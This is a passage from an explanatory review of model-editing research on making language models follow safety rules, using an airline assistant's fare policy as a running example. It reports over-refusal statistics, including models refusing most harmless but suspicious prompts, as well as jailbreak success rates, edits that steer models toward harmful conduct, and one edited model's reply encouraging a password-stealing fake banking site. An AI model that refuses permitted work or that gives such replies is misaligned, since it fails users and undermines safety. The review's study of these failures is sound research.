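Trivia is a poor test for this kind of damage. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, gave edited models harmless instructions, which look more like the editing prompts than trivia questions do. They scored how close in meaning the new answers were to the old ones, with 100 for identical answers. After DINM, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 3.9, Llama 2 7B Chat 13.6 and Mistral 7B Instruct 66.2. The Llama 3 model had almost stopped giving its usual replies to harmless instructions. Tests of safety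 and trivia alone would have missed this, because the model gave safe answers to 99.4 per cent of the unfamiliar harmful prompts and its trivia score fell only from 64.8 to 63.0.

Lu and colleagues' remedy, ToxEdit, separates the decision about when the edit applies from the edit itself. They collect 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, run each through the model, and record the vector at the last token after every layer. For each layer they train a linear support vector machine, a classifier that draws a flat boundary between two sets of vectors, and they keep the layer where it separates harmful from harmless best. Then they copy that layer's W and tune the copy, W\*, on a harmful prompt and its safe answer. When a request arrives, the layer computes

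$$m = \begin{cases} Wk & \text{if the classifier finds the request harmless} \\ W^*k & \text{if it finds the request harmful.} \end{cases}$$

DINM's penalty on changes to ordinary answers is unnecessary here, because harmless requests reach W\* only if the classifier makes a mistake. The design resembles SERAC's, but its classifier takes the model's internal vectors as input, and it uses one alternative matrix instead of a second model.

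On the same three models, similarity to the old answers rose to between 94.6 and 98.0, and about 98 per cent of answers to unfamiliar harmful prompts were safe. When Lu and colleagues removed the classifier and sent every request on Llama 3 through W\*, the share of safe answers rose slightly to 99.3 per cent, but the similarity score fell from 95.4 to 6.7. This suggests that W\* alone makes the model refuse almost everything, and that ToxEdit is selective almost entirely because of the classifier, which needed thousands of labelled prompts. When the classifier's training data contained no jailbreaks, the share of safe answers to new questions in new jailbreaks fell from 98.7 to 74.4 per cent.

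For the airline, this shifts the difficulty to the classifier. Lu and colleagues rely on earlier findings that models form different internal states for malicious and harmless prompts because they learned ethical concepts in pre-training. No model has learned one airline's fare rules that way. Whether "Please move my flight to Tuesday" is allowed also depends on the booking, so the classifier would have to detect the fare class from a booking record in the context.

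### Editing along a direction

Two other methods use many examples to estimate a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to the unwanted (or wanted) behaviour. They then adjust weights throughout the network based on that direction.

In *Model Surgery*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) first train a probe, a linear classifier that tells, for instance, toxic text from harmless text. They feed labelled text to the model, average its internal vectors over all tokens, and train the classifier on these averages. The probe was right on 89.8 per cent of held-out examples for toxicity, 96 per cent for giving in to a jailbreak and 83.1 per cent for negative emotion. The classifier's weights for the unwanted class form a vector p, which points roughly in the direction the model's internal state moves when it produces such text.

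The edit then changes U, the matrix of keys, where ROME and DINM change W. Wang and colleagues search all layers for the rows u that point most nearly opposite to p. These are keys that normally stay inactive when the text is toxic. To each one they add a multiple of p:

$$u' = u + \alpha p, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad u' \cdot h = u \cdot h + \alpha\,(p \cdot h).$$

The extra term is large when the internal state h leans towards toxicity and small otherwise, which roughly limits the edit to toxic cases without a separate switch. When the term is large, previously inactive keys become active and add their values to the output, which pushes the state away from toxicity. Wang and colleagues got better results by activating these keys than by switching off the keys that contribute to toxic output.

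Wang and colleagues changed 16,384 of 352,256 rows in Llama 2 7B, about 1 per cent of the model's weights. Toxicity fell from 51.4 to 5.2 per cent on a set of provocative prompts, and from 79.1 to 39.9 per cent on a second benchmark. The chat version's success at resisting jailbreaks rose only from 64.6 to 77.4 per cent. The jailbreak test is the closest to rule-following because it measures whether the model agrees to do something, and more than a fifth of the attempts still succeeded. Wang and colleagues also made two edits to the same model, one against toxicity and one for a more negative tone, and both took effect, though an airline policy would need considerably more edits.

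Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it generates text. To find the vector, they sort the model's answers by whether they show the wanted behaviour, such as refusing a jailbreak. For each attention or feed-forward block, they then average the output over each group and take the difference, v, between the two averages. Adding v to every token pushes the model towards refusal, whatever the user has asked. Sun and colleagues wanted a more selective change, made in the weights so that the edited model runs on ordinary software.

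They treat the network as a large collection of components. One kind is the output matrix of a single attention head (each attention layer has several heads working in parallel), and the other is a single column of W. For a component with matrix M and input x, the edit is

$$\Delta M = \lambda\, \hat{v}\,\hat{k}^\top, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{M^\top v}{\|M^\top v\|},$$

where $\hat{v}$ is v scaled to length one. This is a rank-one matrix, as in ROME, but no subject supplies the key. Multiplying it by x gives

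$$\Delta M\,x = \lambda\, \hat{v}\;\frac{v^\top M x}{\|M^\top v\|},$$

and $v^\top M x$ measures how strongly the component was already pushing towards refusal on this input. A positive λ therefore amplifies what the component does, in proportion, and a negative λ works against it.

The remaining choice is λ. Let g be the cosine of the angle between v and the component's average output, so that g is positive for components that usually favour refusal and negative for those that usually oppose it. A penalty on the number and size of edits leads to

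$$\lambda = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\, 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}.$$

Sun and colleagues searched a range of settings for the attention heads of Llama 2 that includes ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8. With these values, a component with g = 0.1 is unchanged, one with g = 0.2 gets λ = 1, and one with g = −0.3 gets λ = −3.5. Most components fall below the threshold.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, the average refusal rate under two kinds of jailbreak rose from 49.9 to 88.2 per cent, while accuracy on three tests of maths, programming and common sense fell from 35.5 to 28.0 per cent. On the 70-billion-parameter version, refusals rose from 66.6 to 97.0 per cent, but accuracy fell from 51.8 to 35.7 per cent and the maths score nearly halved. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals rose from 73.9 to 98.2 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. It's unclear why the loss varies so much between models.

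Sun and colleagues tested for excessive refusal with about 1,000 harmless prompts that look suspicious. The original Llama 2 7B Chat, which is known for being cautious, refused 60.1 per cent of them, and the edited model refused 66.4 per cent. With ordinary steering, at a strength that brought jailbreak refusals to 80.1 per cent, the model refused 76.0 per cent of the harmless prompts. The edit is therefore more selective than steering, but it still adds some unwanted refusals.

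Most of the useful safety edits were in a small number of attention heads. This is a drawback for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which don't edit attention. When Sun and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit to teach refusal, the refusal rate rose from 49.9 to 50.3 per cent. They think AlphaEdit's protection of existing keys was too restrictive. But their version also edited only a single feed-forward layer, so where they made the edit could also explain the small gain.

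### Acts, judgements and side effects

Another option is to keep the fact-editing methods and write the rule in the form of a fact. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, call this Behavior Editing. They keep ROME's division into subject, relation and object, but use it for two kinds of edit. In the first, the subject is a situation and the object is an act, and the edit changes what the model would do in that situation. In the second, the subject is an act and the object is a moral judgement, and the edit changes whether the model calls the act wrong. For the airline, the first kind would link "customer asks to change a basic-economy flight" to declining, and the second would link "changing a basic-economy flight" to "not allowed".

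The benchmark BehaviorBench has 1,001 scenarios from ten existing datasets, arranged in three tiers: everyday social norms, fairly clear moral decisions, and dilemmas such as a request for euthanasia. In one of the clear cases, a student discussing a group project can either credit the other members or exaggerate his own part. A language model condenses such scenarios into a short phrase, here "discussing group project contributions", and builds a question around it. The phrase presumably serves as the subject that ROME requires.

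Huang and colleagues tested nine open-weight models and found that ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning reliably produced the intended answer, whether the edit aimed at good or bad conduct. A third method, which only puts the new behaviour in the prompt, was less dependable. They also tried prompting on 20 proprietary models, whose weights outsiders can't edit, and it worked much better for good conduct than for bad. Models that were recent in 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7, resisted harmful instructions better than their predecessors.

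More surprisingly, a single edit could also change a model's answers in scenarios the edit did not mention. Huang and colleagues made one edit, then measured how often the model gave the morally right answer across a whole dataset. An edit towards good conduct could raise that share broadly, and one towards harmful conduct could lower it. The share changed most for questions about justice and virtue, and less for questions about duties, the closest of these categories to a company rule.

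This spread is a failure of locality, which Huang and colleagues' own definition of an edit requires, though someone trying to instil general decency may welcome it. An airline that edits in one refusal would want to know whether the assistant has also become stricter about baggage or refunds. The moral datasets don't measure this, and neither do the tests of general ability that Huang and colleagues ran on Llama 3 8B, which showed almost no change. One of those tests, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, may have been a poor measure of any change. Huang and colleagues report a score of 99.6 per cent before editing, but Sun and colleagues measured 74.7 per cent for the same model.

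Huang and colleagues found no substantial difference between editing a model's acts and editing its judgements. However, they took the scenarios for acts from one source and those for judgements from others, so they didn't test whether a model that has learned to call something wrong also stops doing it. The "acts" were also answers to questions about what the model would do, and no model in the study had access to a booking tool.

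### One rule in several forms

A model can state a general rule correctly and still get a particular case wrong. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, studied this with 200 rules of mathematics and physics. Each rule appears as a formula, a description in words and a worked instance, and the edit replaces all three with false versions. In one case, the formula for the geometric mean of a and b changes from √(ab) to √(a + b). The description becomes "taking the square root of the sum of the numbers", and the geometric mean of 16 and 9 becomes 5 instead of 12.

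They repeated the noise-and-restore experiment that Meng and colleagues used to locate facts, separately for each form. In GPT-J, restoring layers 2 to 4 helped most with formulas and descriptions, and layers 13 to 15 with instances. Two Qwen models showed nearly the same pattern. In Llama 3 8B the two ranges were closer together, at layers 7 to 9 and 15 to 16.

Their editing method therefore makes two MEMIT-style updates, one in the early layers for the formula and description and another in the middle layers for the instance. They compared it with ROME, MEMIT and two methods that don't change the weights, using two measures designed for rules. Instance portability is how often the model applies the new rule correctly to numbers, and rule understanding is how consistently it follows the rule across the three forms. Averaged over four models, the method beat the best alternative by 13.91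 percentage points on instance portability and 50.19 on rule understanding. The best alternative was in every case a prompt that contained the edited knowledge.

Most of the gain in rule understanding seems to come from teaching the three forms together rather than from spreading the edit over distant layers. The rival methods were tested with each form separately, whereas the new method edited all three into the model. In a further test on Qwen2-7B, Wang and colleagues edited all three forms in a single block of neighbouring layers. Rule understanding reached 82.5 per cent, against 19.6 for standard MEMIT and 87.6 for the full method. Spreading the edit mattered more for instances, where it raised portability from 50.6 to 64.6 per cent. The full method did much worse throughout on Llama 3 8B, reaching 41.2 per cent on portability and 45.9 on rule understanding. The edited model gave the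 intended answer to only 54.2 per cent of the edited prompts themselves.

These rules of science describe how quantities are related, whereas the airline's rule tells an agent what not to do. But the airline's rule comes in similar forms: the sentence in the policy, an explanation in plainer words, and the case of a customer who has a Monday ticket and wants to fly on Tuesday. If a model handles these in different layers too, editing only the sentence could produce an assistant that recites the rule correctly but still changes the ticket. A developer would do well to include worked cases in the edit and test it on other cases.

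The airline's task looks harder than those in the study for two reasons. Wang and colleagues left out rules that were "heavily conditional", while the fare rule has to coexist with permitted cabin changes and a 24-hour cancellation window. Their example prompts also name the rule's subject, which customers often won't do. Even the worked instances use the term "geometric mean" in the question about 16 and 9.

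## Do edited models keep to the rule?

Researchers usually score a safety edit with a classifier that labels each answer safe or unsafe. If an edited model answers a question about hacking a cash machine with "Car. Car. Car. Car", the classifier labels the answer safe, and the edit counts as a success. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) give this example in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. They call it pseudo-detoxification when output passes as safe only because the edit has damaged the model's ability to write.

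### Safe answers with no content

Dong and colleagues edited six open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B. They edited them with DINM, which adjusts one layer to favour a safe answer, and FT-M, a restricted form of fine-tuning. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each answer was safe, and a simple repetition detector to flag answers that are dominated by a single token, consist mostly of repeated phrases, or end in a loop. The detector catches only extreme cases, so it would miss a fluent but useless answer.

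They first applied DINM at one fixed setting and tested the models on 50 jailbreak prompts from SafeEdit. Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but the edited Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral models produced almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition. The original DINM experiments also relied on a classifier to count safe answers, and it's unclear how many of those answers were just repetition.

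Lowering the learning rate or taking fewer steps doesn't solve the problem. Dong and colleagues tried between 1 and 15 gradient-descent steps at five learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 (the learning rate sets the size of each step). On Mistral 7B, the larger rates removed nearly all unsafe answers but made the text highly repetitive. At smaller rates, unsafe answers declined gradually with more steps while repetition rose, and the decline levelled off before reaching zero. Most of the other models behaved similarly. Qwen2-7B was an exception under DINM, but it too became repetitive under FT-M.

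Dong and colleagues counted both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures, and chose the setting with the fewest failures for each model. For DINM, this was 2 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005 on Mistral 7B and 13 steps at 0.0005 on Qwen2-7B. When they tested these settings on a new set of 100 prompts, 40 of them from a different source, the results in English differed from those in the tuning experiments and were sometimes worse. A developer who tunes and evaluates an edit on the same prompts will probably overstate how well it works.

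### Ten edits and nine languages

The airline's policy has well over a dozen rules, so one successful edit would not be enough. Dong and colleagues picked ten unsafe requests at random and used DINM to edit each model for one request after another, testing on all ten after every edit. Llama 2 7B was the only model whose failures fell steadily, as they would if the edits simply added up. On Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3, repetition increased sharply. Ministral's output stayed fluent, but the edits seemed to interfere with one another and unsafe answers increased. Qwen2-7B, the most robust model in the earlier tests, got worse after more than eight edits.

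The experiment used only ten requests in a single order, so there is probably nothing special about the number eight. Dong and colleagues reply, reasonably, that a robust method shouldn't depend on a lucky order. All ten edits also taught the model roughly the same thing, to refuse. The airline's rules are more varied, so they are probably no easier to combine.

The language tests used the 100 prompts translated into Spanish, French, Chinese, Bengali, Hindi, Thai, Malay and Vietnamese. When models were edited and tested in the same language, only Qwen2-7B with DINM did well in every language. DINM was much less effective on the other models, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and in some languages it made Ministral less safe. Edits made in English mostly failed to protect the models in other languages, and the main exception was again Qwen2-7B with DINM.

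Two annotators checked some of the Qwen2-7B answers by hand. Before editing, 90 of the 100 Chinese prompts drew an unsafe answer. After DINM, the number was 3 with Chinese edits and 2 with English ones. After FT-M, it was 82 with Chinese edits and 41 with English ones, which is odd, because Dong and colleagues conclude that FT-M edits hardly transfer between languages. Repetition may explain some of the drop to 41, since these counts cover only unsafe answers. The annotators agreed with the classifier at least 95 per cent of the time, but they checked the model with the least repetition, so we can infer little from this about the classifier's reliability on the other five models.

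### Edits that take over other questions

An edit can also hold too strongly. Suppose a developer edits a model so that Steve Jobs, not Bill Gates, founded Microsoft. Asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended, the model should now answer Reed College, but it may well answer "Steve Jobs". Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, call this editing overfit, and built a benchmark named EVOKE to measure it. For each question they check whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the answer inserted by the edit. On GPT-J, the percentages of questions that passed were:

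| | Which college did Microsoft's founder attend? | When was Microsoft founded? | Who founded Amazon? | Who founded Amazon? (after a sentence restating the edit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.2 | 80.4 | 84.3 | 64.8 |
| ROME | 34.9 | 6.8 | 79.6 | 32.6 |
| MEMIT | 50.5 | 17.7 | 82.1 | 39.3 |
| ROME with LTI | 69.8 | 28.4 | 81.9 | 49.7 |

The column headings are examples of each type of question. ROME did worst on other questions about the edited subject, where the edited model gave the inserted answer an average probability of 54 per cent and the right answer 2 per cent. By the usual measures these were excellent edits, since the new answer was more probable than the old one on 99.3 per cent of rewordings. The locality test in CounterFact wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it corresponds to the plain question about Amazon, on which ROME scored almost as well as the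 unedited model.

ROME's design suggests why this happens. The model processes text from left to right, so its internal vector at the word "Microsoft" depends only on the text up to that point. The edited layer therefore computes the same key at that word in "Microsoft was founded by" and "Microsoft was founded in the year", and adds the same push towards "Steve Jobs" in both. Only later computation can distinguish the two prompts. An edit that ties "basic economy" to "changes are not allowed" could likewise make the model give that reply to a customer who asks whether basic economy includes a carry-on bag. A locality test with questions only about changes to other fares would miss this error.

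Zhang and colleagues found four general remedies ineffective: limiting the size of the change, editing in batches, spreading the edit over several layers and adding training examples. Their own remedy, Learn the Inference (LTI), constrains the edit so that the model's intermediate steps resemble those of an unedited model that has the new fact in its prompt. LTI helped considerably and lowered success on rewordings only to 96.3 per cent, but the edited model still failed most other questions about the same subject. The models they tested are old, and newer methods may do better. *REACT* (2025) and *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) both use EVOKE as a test, so researchers evidently don't regard the problem as solved.

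### Consequences that nobody edited

A rule has consequences beyond its wording. For example, a rule against changing basic-economy bookings also forbids moving only the return flight. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) generate tests of such consequences automatically. Their software searches DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, for regularities such as "spouses share a nationality", and a language model turns these into questions. If an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's nationality from British to Australian, the edited model has to answer a question about her husband's nationality.

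One study tested three editing methods on versions of GPT-2, using 831 questions from one dataset and 961 from another. In the most extreme case, a constrained form of fine-tuning on GPT-2 Large scored 24.6 out of 100 on the edited facts and 0.5 on related ones, measured by word overlap with the expected answer.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Even on the edited facts, no method produced the exact answer more than 7.6 per cent of the time, so most of the edits themselves had failed. A third method, which alters individual neurons, scored 14.3 on related facts and only 1.3 on the edited ones. A failed edit can hardly have changed the model's answers on related facts, though Moteu Ngoli and colleagues take this result as a promising sign of generalisation. The score on related facts is more likely higher because many of those questions don't depend on the edit. One of their samples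 asks for Carl Sagan's occupation, which a model might know anyway, and the results don't include an unedited model for comparison. The rules aren't strictly logical either, since a woman can change her citizenship without changing her husband's. EVOKE's question about the founder's college is a better test because its answer follows from the edit.

### Damage from many edits

In 2024 the main worry was that repeated editing would ruin the whole model. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made factual edits to Llama 2 7B one at a time and tracked its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The unedited model scored 45.9 per cent. With ROME it scored 44.2 after 20 edits, 27.0 after 50 and 0.1 after 100. With MEMIT it still scored 44.3 per cent after 100 edits, but had fallen to zero by 500. Random guessing would earn about 25 per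 cent, so a score of zero means the model had stopped giving usable answers. After 10,000 edits, the models they tested returned empty strings or random characters.

Two other methods, PMET and MEND, kept Llama 2's score at about 45.7 per cent through 1,000 edits, but PMET reduced Mistral 7B's score to zero after only 20. The exam scores also don't show whether the edits worked, since a method that changes very little in a model will not damage it. Safety scores declined after dozens of edits, but with many methods they improved again at 100. Li, Liu and colleagues suspected that the scores improved because the model had broken down, and Dong and colleagues later documented much the same illusion.

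Newer methods have reduced this damage a great deal. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, start from a sample of ordinary text on which the model should keep performing well. Let θ₀ be the original weights and θ the edited ones. They approximate the harm to performance on that text by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_0)^\top G\,(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where the matrix G describes how sharply performance worsens in each direction. At every step of gradient descent they remove the part of the update that lies along the sharp directions, and keep the rest. Take a model with two weights, where G has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An update of (1, 1) would do about 50 units of harm. Removing the first component leaves (0, 1), which does 0.005.

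G is far too large to store for a real model. For a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, it would have about 280 trillion entries. CrispEdit approximates G with two smaller matrices per layer, which together have about 34 million entries.

The method allows more kinds of change than AlphaEdit, which keeps a layer's output the same for every protected key. Ikram and colleagues prove that any update that keeps these outputs the same also meets their condition for that layer. An update can also meet the condition while changing some of these outputs, because a layer's output can often change without affecting the model's performance.

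They made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct from each of three datasets. The model wrote out its answers in full and another language model judged them, which is a harder test than comparing the probabilities of two answers. These are the percentages for CounterFact:

| | Edit success, question-answering prompt | Edit success, question alone | MMLU | Following instructions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
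| Unedited | 1.2 | 0.3 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.6 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 69.3 | 67.5 | 76.5 |

Ikram and colleagues report an average loss of general ability below 1 per cent, and their figures support this. Over five tests, the average fell by 0.8 points after the CounterFact edits and by less on the other two datasets. Scores on a set of science questions fell by 3 to 4 points, but gains elsewhere, mainly in maths, partly offset this loss in the average. The overall result is still very different from the collapse in 2024.

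The edits themselves are less dependable. When no prompt set up the question as a question-answering task, CrispEdit's success on CounterFact fell by half, to below AlphaEdit's. On the WikiBigEdit dataset it was 28.4 per cent, against 73.9 for AlphaEdit. A version that adds the edits in successive batches did better on bare questions, but still succeeded only 39.1 per cent of the time on CounterFact and 40.8 on WikiBigEdit. An airline's customers write in many styles, so an edit that depends on how the prompt introduces the question would be a poor safeguard. The edits in these experiments were also facts, and we don't yet know whether the method can add a prohibition with as little damage.

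### Does safety have its own place in the weights?

Editing would be easier if a model kept its safe behaviour in a distinct set of weights. DINM's designers had a similar idea when they described a toxic region. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) examined four published methods for finding such "safety regions". The methods look for individual weights, rows and columns of weight matrices, weights in a LoRA correction, and whole layers. They are not editing methods, but they rest on the same assumption. If a safety region is a property of the model, a method should find the same region whichever harmful prompts it starts from.

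Li, Su and colleagues ran each method on ten sets of harmful prompts, which gave ten regions S₁ to S₁₀, and measured their overlap as

$$\frac{|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_{10}|}{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_{10}|}.$$

The overlap equals 1 if all ten regions are identical and 0 if no weight appears in all of them. For most combinations of model and method, it was between 0.28 and 0.72. The LoRA method scored 0.01 on Mistral 7B, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the results of the method for finding layers. When they removed the weights that also matter for harmless requests, the overlap dropped further. For rows and columns in Llama 2 7B Chat, it fell from 0.62 to 0.16.

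A score of 0.28 is well above chance, because a weight counts only if it appears in all ten regions, and ten random selections of 1 per cent of the weights would have almost none in common. So some weights do seem to matter consistently for safety, but many of them also serve ordinary tasks. The overlap also depends on the choice of prompts. In one test on Llama 3 8B, nine prompt sets from the same source led to similar regions, and adding a tenth from elsewhere cut the remaining overlap by 23.7 per cent.

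If safe and ordinary behaviour share weights, a strong edit to one will tend to damage the other, which fits the repetition that Dong and colleagues found. The link is only suggestive, because Li, Su and colleagues measured where the regions lie but did not edit them. They stress that their results don't refute the successes reported for these methods. No model has been trained on the airline's fare rules, so there may be no region for them.

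### How to test an edited rule

If the airline has edited its whole policy into an assistant, it should test the model with every edit in place, because Dong and colleagues found that edits that work alone can fail together. If it adds the edits one by one, it should also try several orders. The test prompts must be new, not the ones used to choose the learning rate.

Some prompts should fall under the rule without resembling the edit, with the fare class visible only in the booking record. Others should be in Spanish or Hindi, or come from a customer who argues. An equal number should look similar but need a different answer, such as a question about bags on a basic-economy ticket, a request for a cabin upgrade, or a cancellation within 24 hours of booking. EVOKE suggests that an edit is most likely to go wrong on these questions about the same fare.

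The airline should have the assistant write its replies in full, and count a reply as a failure if it breaches the policy, is broken or is needlessly unhelpful. The airline should also run the same prompts on the unedited model with the policy in its prompt. Prompting alone matched or beat DINM's edit on unfamiliar requests, so without this comparison the airline can't tell whether the edit was worth making.

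The number of prompts matters more than most of these studies allow for. A model that breaks a rule 3 per cent of the time still has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 100 independent prompts without a breach. Ruling out a breach rate of one in a thousand with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 prompts with no breach.

It also has to give the assistant its booking tools and check the database afterwards, because all the experiments above scored only text.

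## Does editing do better than fine-tuning?

Editing seems to let an airline that revises its fare rules every season update its assistant just as easily. The editing method DINM works from a single example, whereas preference training often takes thousands of labelled pairs. *CounterMoral* makes a similar case for editing moral judgements. It predicts that edits will let a developer adapt one model to different cultures at a lower cost than collecting new human feedback, and with fewer side effects because each edit has a narrow target.

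In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) tested part of this case by comparing an editing method, ProFS, directly with DPO. Such comparisons are uncommon. In a later web summary with the same title, Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025) call editing "a niche practice" and complain that papers on training compare new methods only with other training methods, and papers on editing only with other edits. The four comparisons below cover toxic language, moral judgements, facts and expert opinions, but not a company's rules. Editing did best when examples were scarce or badly labelled. In the other cases, well-run fine-tuning mostly matched or beat it.

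### Removing a direction from the weights

ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) starts from pairs of texts that continue the same prompt, one toxic and one harmless. For each pair i, it records the model's internal vector at the last token of each text in a given layer, $x_i^+$ for the toxic text and $x_i^-$ for the harmless one. Because the two texts share a prompt, subtracting one vector from the other should cancel much of the information about the topic and leave the information about toxicity.

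Some of what remains is worth keeping. Uppaal and colleagues averaged the harmless vectors to get a mean, μ, and found that it corresponds to commas and to common words such as "the" and "and". They remove the part of each difference that lies along μ:

$$t_i = \left(I - \frac{\mu\mu^\top}{\|\mu\|^2}\right)(x_i^+ - x_i^-).$$

They then stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix T and apply singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, in order of how much of T each accounts for. In GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters, the first two directions corresponded to swear words and insults, and the next two to subjects such as politics. For this model they keep only the first two. With $P = v_1v_1^\top + v_2v_2^\top$, the edit to the second feed-forward matrix is

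$$W' = (I - P)W.$$

Before the edit, the layer's output was m = Wk. The edited layer produces m without its component along the toxic directions. AlphaEdit also uses a projection, but to keep the layer's output unchanged for certain keys. ProFS projects the layer's output whatever the key, so its edit applies to every request.

Suppose vectors have two entries and the only toxic direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). If the layer's output before the edit is (2, 1), its component along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the edit subtracts 2v and leaves (0.8, −0.6). If the output is (−2, −1), its component along v is −2, which points away from toxicity. The edit removes that component too and leaves (−0.8, 0.6).

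This does little harm for toxic language, because it is enough for the layer to contribute nothing either way. But for a fare rule, if the airline built its pairs from replies that agree to a change and replies that decline it, the edit would weaken the layer's push towards declining as much as its push towards agreeing. It would do this for every fare, including those that allow changes.

### Few pairs and wrong labels

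Uppaal and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text and had a classifier score the continuations. The unedited model scored 48.0 per cent for toxicity. After editing or training, the scores were:

| | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pairs | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| 50 pairs | 47.4 | 30.6 |
| 500 pairs | 37.6 | 26.8 |
| 1,000 pairs | 37.6 | 26.6 |
| 500 pairs, 10% of labels wrong | 42.1 | 26.5 |
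| 500 pairs, half of labels wrong | 51.4 | 28.2 |

With 50 pairs, ProFS had already made most of its eventual improvement, while DPO had improved very little. An airline could write 50 pairs in an afternoon. But the DPO results may understate what training can do. They hardly improved between 500 and 1,000 pairs, and 2,000 pairs brought the score only to about 36, so something other than a shortage of data was probably limiting DPO. Uppaal and colleagues used default settings from earlier work and stopped training when progress levelled off.

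ProFS also cost more in fluency. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 29.7 to 32.5 after ProFS with 500 pairs and stayed at 29.8 after DPO. On Mistral 7B, the scores on seven tests of general ability average 64.2 before editing, 64.6 after DPO and 63.2 after ProFS. (These averages come from the individual test scores, which don't quite match the averages that Uppaal and colleagues print.)

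The results with wrong labels follow from the algebra. The directions that singular value decomposition finds are the eigenvectors of

$$T^\top T = \sum_i t_i t_i^\top.$$

Swapping the labels in a pair turns $t_i$ into $-t_i$, and $(-t_i)(-t_i)^\top = t_i t_i^\top$, so the sum stays the same. The mean μ changes slightly, because some toxic texts now count as harmless. In effect, ProFS hardly uses the labels. It finds and removes whatever differs most consistently between the two texts in a pair. If the airline's refusals were always longer than its acceptances, the edit might remove something to do with length.

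When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information, so DPO could not have succeeded in that test. The row with 10 per cent of labels wrong is closer to what a company would face with hurried annotators. DPO lost more than two fifths of its improvement in that row, while ProFS lost none.

With 500 pairs on one graphics card, ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO took 187, a saving of less than three minutes. The 16 seconds don't include the search for good settings, and poor settings can be worse than no edit. When Uppaal and colleagues edited layers 1 to 10 of GPT-2 medium instead of 15 to 24, toxicity rose to 74.6 per cent. When they skipped the step that removes μ, toxicity fell to 9.9 per cent, the best score of all, but perplexity tripled and the model wrote gibberish, another case of pseudo-detoxification.

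Swear words are an easy target, but Uppaal and colleagues also tried to edit something closer to conduct. They edited Mistral 7B using 500 pairs from a dataset of helpful and harmless answers. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred the edited model's answers to the original's 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.1 per cent for a model fine-tuned with DPO. These win rates don't measure whether the model refuses. In one published example, a user wants to build a fake banking site to steal colleagues' passwords. The edited model tells the user that it can't be done, then that the user can try, and finally that "you'll probably succeed, but you'll probably get caught". The judge preferred this to the original answer, but an airline's assistant would need to decline a ticket change more clearly.

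### An edit as one step of training

At the start of DPO training, the model being trained is identical to the starting model, so both log-ratios in the DPO loss are zero. The first step therefore weights every pair equally, raising the log-probability of each preferred text and lowering that of each rejected one.

Uppaal and colleagues work out this step for a simplified model, in which a single matrix W turns an internal vector x into a score $w_y^\top W x$ for each possible next token y. Apart from a normalising term, which they treat as cancelling out, the first step changes W in proportion to

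$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_i^-(x_i^-)^\top - w_i^+(x_i^+)^\top\right),$$

where $w_i^-$ and $w_i^+$ are the output vectors of the tokens that come next in the harmless and the toxic text. The step depends on a contrast between the same internal vectors that ProFS subtracts from each other.

They then assume that a toxic text's vector is the sum of four parts: common words, topic, toxicity and random noise. The harmless text's vector has all of these except toxicity. DPO's first step averages over pairs, so the toxic part adds up while the noise gradually cancels. With four times as many pairs, the noise shrinks only by about half. Singular value decomposition instead extracts the few directions that all the differences share, and it can often do so with far fewer pairs. For this reason, Uppaal and colleagues describe ProFS as a denoised version of a single DPO step.

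They checked the idea by calculating DPO's first step on GPT-2 medium from 8, 32 and 128 pairs and measuring how much of it lay in the toxic directions. The share was well above that of a random matrix and grew with the number of pairs. But a random matrix is easy to beat, because two directions out of the model's 1,024 would capture only about 4 per cent of such a matrix's length. The derivation also covers only the first of DPO's many steps, and each later step depends on the model that the previous ones produced. There is a good case that the two methods start out in a similar direction, but the derivation does not show that they reach the same result.

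### Moral judgements and a weak baseline

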